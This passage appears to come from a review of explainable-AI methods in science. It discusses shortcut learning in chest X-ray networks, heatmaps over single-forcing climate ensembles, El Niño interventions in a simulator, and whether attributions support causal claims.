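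*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a real medical case in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on held-out images, but the heatmaps highlighted some features unrelated to disease, including the markers that show left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the heatmaps had correctly shown that the networks used the markers. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

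Testing at new hospitals exposed this error, but it can't expose all errors of this kind. Oh and Jin consider how patients are positioned for the X-ray, which may correlate with the diagnosis in every available dataset. A network that uses positioning and one that uses signs of disease would then make the same predictions on all of them. Telling the two networks apart would require data without this correlation, for example from a ward that positions all its patients the same way. Knowing to look for such data requires an understanding of patients and hospitals that the heatmap doesn't provide.

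They also argue that even a network whose outputs match nature on every input may reach them by different internal steps. Accuracy measures how well outputs match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network, so neither checks whether the network works as nature does. They conclude that no improvement in accuracy or faithfulness can justify a claim about how the phenomenon is structured.

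This last case matters more for claims about internal mechanisms than for claims about which inputs have an effect. If a network gives the right output for every input, including inputs set by hand, then it responds to changes as nature does. A faithful account of its responses would therefore be correct about nature, even if the network adds up 458 ocean contributions in some strange order. The practical difficulty remains that observations contain only the combinations of inputs that occurred naturally. To learn about the others, someone has to run an experiment or use a physical theory.

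### Simulations with one factor held fixed

Climate scientists can rerun the twentieth century without pollution only in a climate model. *Detecting Climate Signals Using Explainable AI With Single-Forcing Large Ensembles* (Labe and Barnes, 2021) used three sets of simulations from the climate model CESM1. The first included all the main influences on the climate, the second held greenhouse gases at their 1920 levels, and the third held industrial aerosols at their 1920 levels. Aerosols are fine particles that mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight.

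For each set, they trained a small fully connected network to identify the year from a temperature map, a task Bommer and colleagues later adopted. They also gave the trained networks maps based on observations from 1920 to 2015.

| Simulations used for training | Score over the North Atlantic | Score over Southeast Asia | Ordering of the observed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All influences | Intermediate | High | Better after 1980 than before |
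| Aerosols fixed at 1920 levels | Highest | Low | Best, but dates off by about four decades |
| Greenhouse gases fixed at 1920 levels | Lowest | High | No skill |

The heatmap shows where the network finds signs of the date, but the temperatures there don't cause the date. Comparing the simulations does give evidence about causes. Southeast Asia mattered much less when aerosols stayed constant than when they changed over time, so aerosols probably produced the signal there. Labe and Barnes also retrained each network 100 times with different simulations for training and testing, and the regional scores varied little.

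The causal information comes from the simulations, though. Subtracting the average temperatures of one set of simulations from those of another would show the effect of aerosols without a neural network. The heatmaps add information about where that effect helps to tell one year from another, given everything else that is changing. They can't show whether warming or cooling helped, because the researchers used a version of LRP that returns only positive evidence.

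The effect measured by switching off a factor can also depend on which other factors are present. Suppose greenhouse gases alone warm a region by 2°C, aerosols alone cool it by 1°C, and both together warm it by 1.3°C. The aerosols' effect is then −1°C without the greenhouse gases and −0.7°C with them. The same problem arises when dividing credit for a product between the variables being multiplied, and even a perfect simulation doesn't remove it.

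The network trained on simulations in which aerosols didn't change ordered the observed years more accurately than the one trained on the most realistic simulations. But the two networks' heatmaps for the observations looked broadly similar, so the heatmaps alone couldn't have shown which network would work better on the real climate. Labe and Barnes suggest that temperatures in CESM1 may respond to aerosols differently than in the real climate. If so, even a well-controlled simulation could point to the wrong cause in nature.

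### Pushing a simulated Pacific towards El Niño

Hui and colleagues tested this more directly. They increased or decreased the pattern that an explanation method had highlighted for an extreme El Niño in the state of the Zebiak–Cane model, and observed the effect.

They made nine small changes over three months, calculated to produce a chosen amount of the pattern in the model. Many sets of changes could do this, and the calculation favoured combinations of variables that commonly occur together in the simulator. They then let the model run freely for ten months.

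Reducing the pattern before the extreme El Niño weakened the event and eventually reversed it, while increasing it had little further effect. The researchers also started from ten ordinary states and gave each the same amount of the pattern as before the extreme event. Nine reached temperatures between 4.33 and 4.59°C above normal, close to the original event's 4.45°C, and the tenth reached 3.16°C. For La Niña, nine of the ten calculations succeeded, and temperatures fell to between 1.46 and 1.86°C below normal, compared with 2.14°C in the original event.

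In the same test, the paper's own method produced the most warming on average of the methods compared. For La Niña, it cooled the Pacific about as much as Gradient did. Both methods always changed the temperature in the intended direction, whereas Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP were less consistent. Their inconsistency isn't necessarily a fault, since an attribution doesn't indicate which way to change the inputs.

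An average of the states before the strongest past events, which requires no neural network, also worked every time and matched the best methods for La Niña. The network's explanation was therefore clearly better than the average only for El Niño.

These are real interventions on the simulated ocean, so they are much better evidence about causes than changing the network's inputs. But they don't show that every highlighted variable is a cause, because the changes also affect other variables. In the sea-level example, suppose a heatmap highlights only the sea level. Sea level has variance 1.25 and covariance 1 with the stored heat. The most typical way to raise it by 1 therefore also raises the heat by

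$$\frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8.$$

An El Niño would follow, and the sea level would seem to have caused it.

Changing one variable at a time would separate the two. In the Zebiak–Cane model, researchers could raise the warm layer without changing the currents, or change only the unexplained patch in the southeastern Pacific. Such changes break the usual correlations and so create an unusual state. A neural network may respond arbitrarily to that state because its training data included nothing like it. A physical simulator still uses equations to determine what happens next, so it is better suited to this experiment, as long as the equations hold in that state.

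### Hypotheses or understandable components

Some researchers treat a heatmap only as a source of hypotheses. Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, suggests comparing what a successful network uses with what experts already believe. Agreement may increase trust in the network, and disagreement may be worth investigating. He requires the explanation to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts, and assumes the network is causal.

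That assumption is stronger than his proposal needs, since a hypothesis only has to be worth testing. It also obscures a problem in his own example, a thought experiment about predicting heatwaves in Indochina. In the explanation, rising temperatures over the previous two days are the main indicator, and high pressure has a supporting role. But a lasting high-pressure system could have caused both the earlier heat and the heatwave, in which case the rising temperatures would be an early sign of the heatwave and not a cause of it.

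*Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024) is more optimistic. It describes explanation methods as interpreting relationships "directly from the data" and lists examples involving tropical cyclones, floods and wildfires. But the methods interpret a network fitted to the data, so the relationships they find may matter only for the network's predictions and not in the Earth system itself.

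*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) offers a more careful defence, arguing that scientists can learn from imperfect explanations if they know where those explanations are wrong, just as they learn from simplified models that are false in many details. Synthetic tests help by revealing some of these errors, such as the lost signs of α1β0. Oh and Jin also accept heatmaps as a source of possible explanations, but only alongside other support, such as existing theory, evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or a new experiment. Without that support, scientists can't tell a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data.

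O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, want scientists to look inside the network. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, scientists know how well a model performs. At the second, they know how its outputs relate to its inputs, which heatmaps can show. At the third, they can identify the component responsible for a success or an error. Climate modellers often do this with physical models, for example by tracing a bias to the way a model represents clouds.

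One example is a network with layers that enforce the conservation of energy. If the network violates conservation, the modeller knows to look for the fault in those layers. But such layers rule out only some errors. Suppose 10 units of energy enter a region, of which 4 warm the ground and 6 evaporate water. A network that predicts 7 units for warming and 3 for evaporation conserves energy but gets both amounts wrong.

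Another example is a design that adapts a network to the Earth's spherical shape. SFNO, the AI model from the cyclone Xynthia comparison, has this design but still had the unexplained sensitivity to conditions high in the atmosphere. Knowing the purpose of one component didn't rule out a questionable dependence elsewhere in the network.

O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that even physical climate models are hard to analyze one component at a time, because the components influence one another. Their third example is a method for finding which neurons control objects such as trees or doors in generated pictures. Researchers apply it after training, which suggests that studying a network's components is compatible with explaining a finished network. A climate scientist could use a heatmap to find a suspicious region, trace it to a group of neurons, and then change the corresponding process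 in a physical simulator to see whether the outcome changes.
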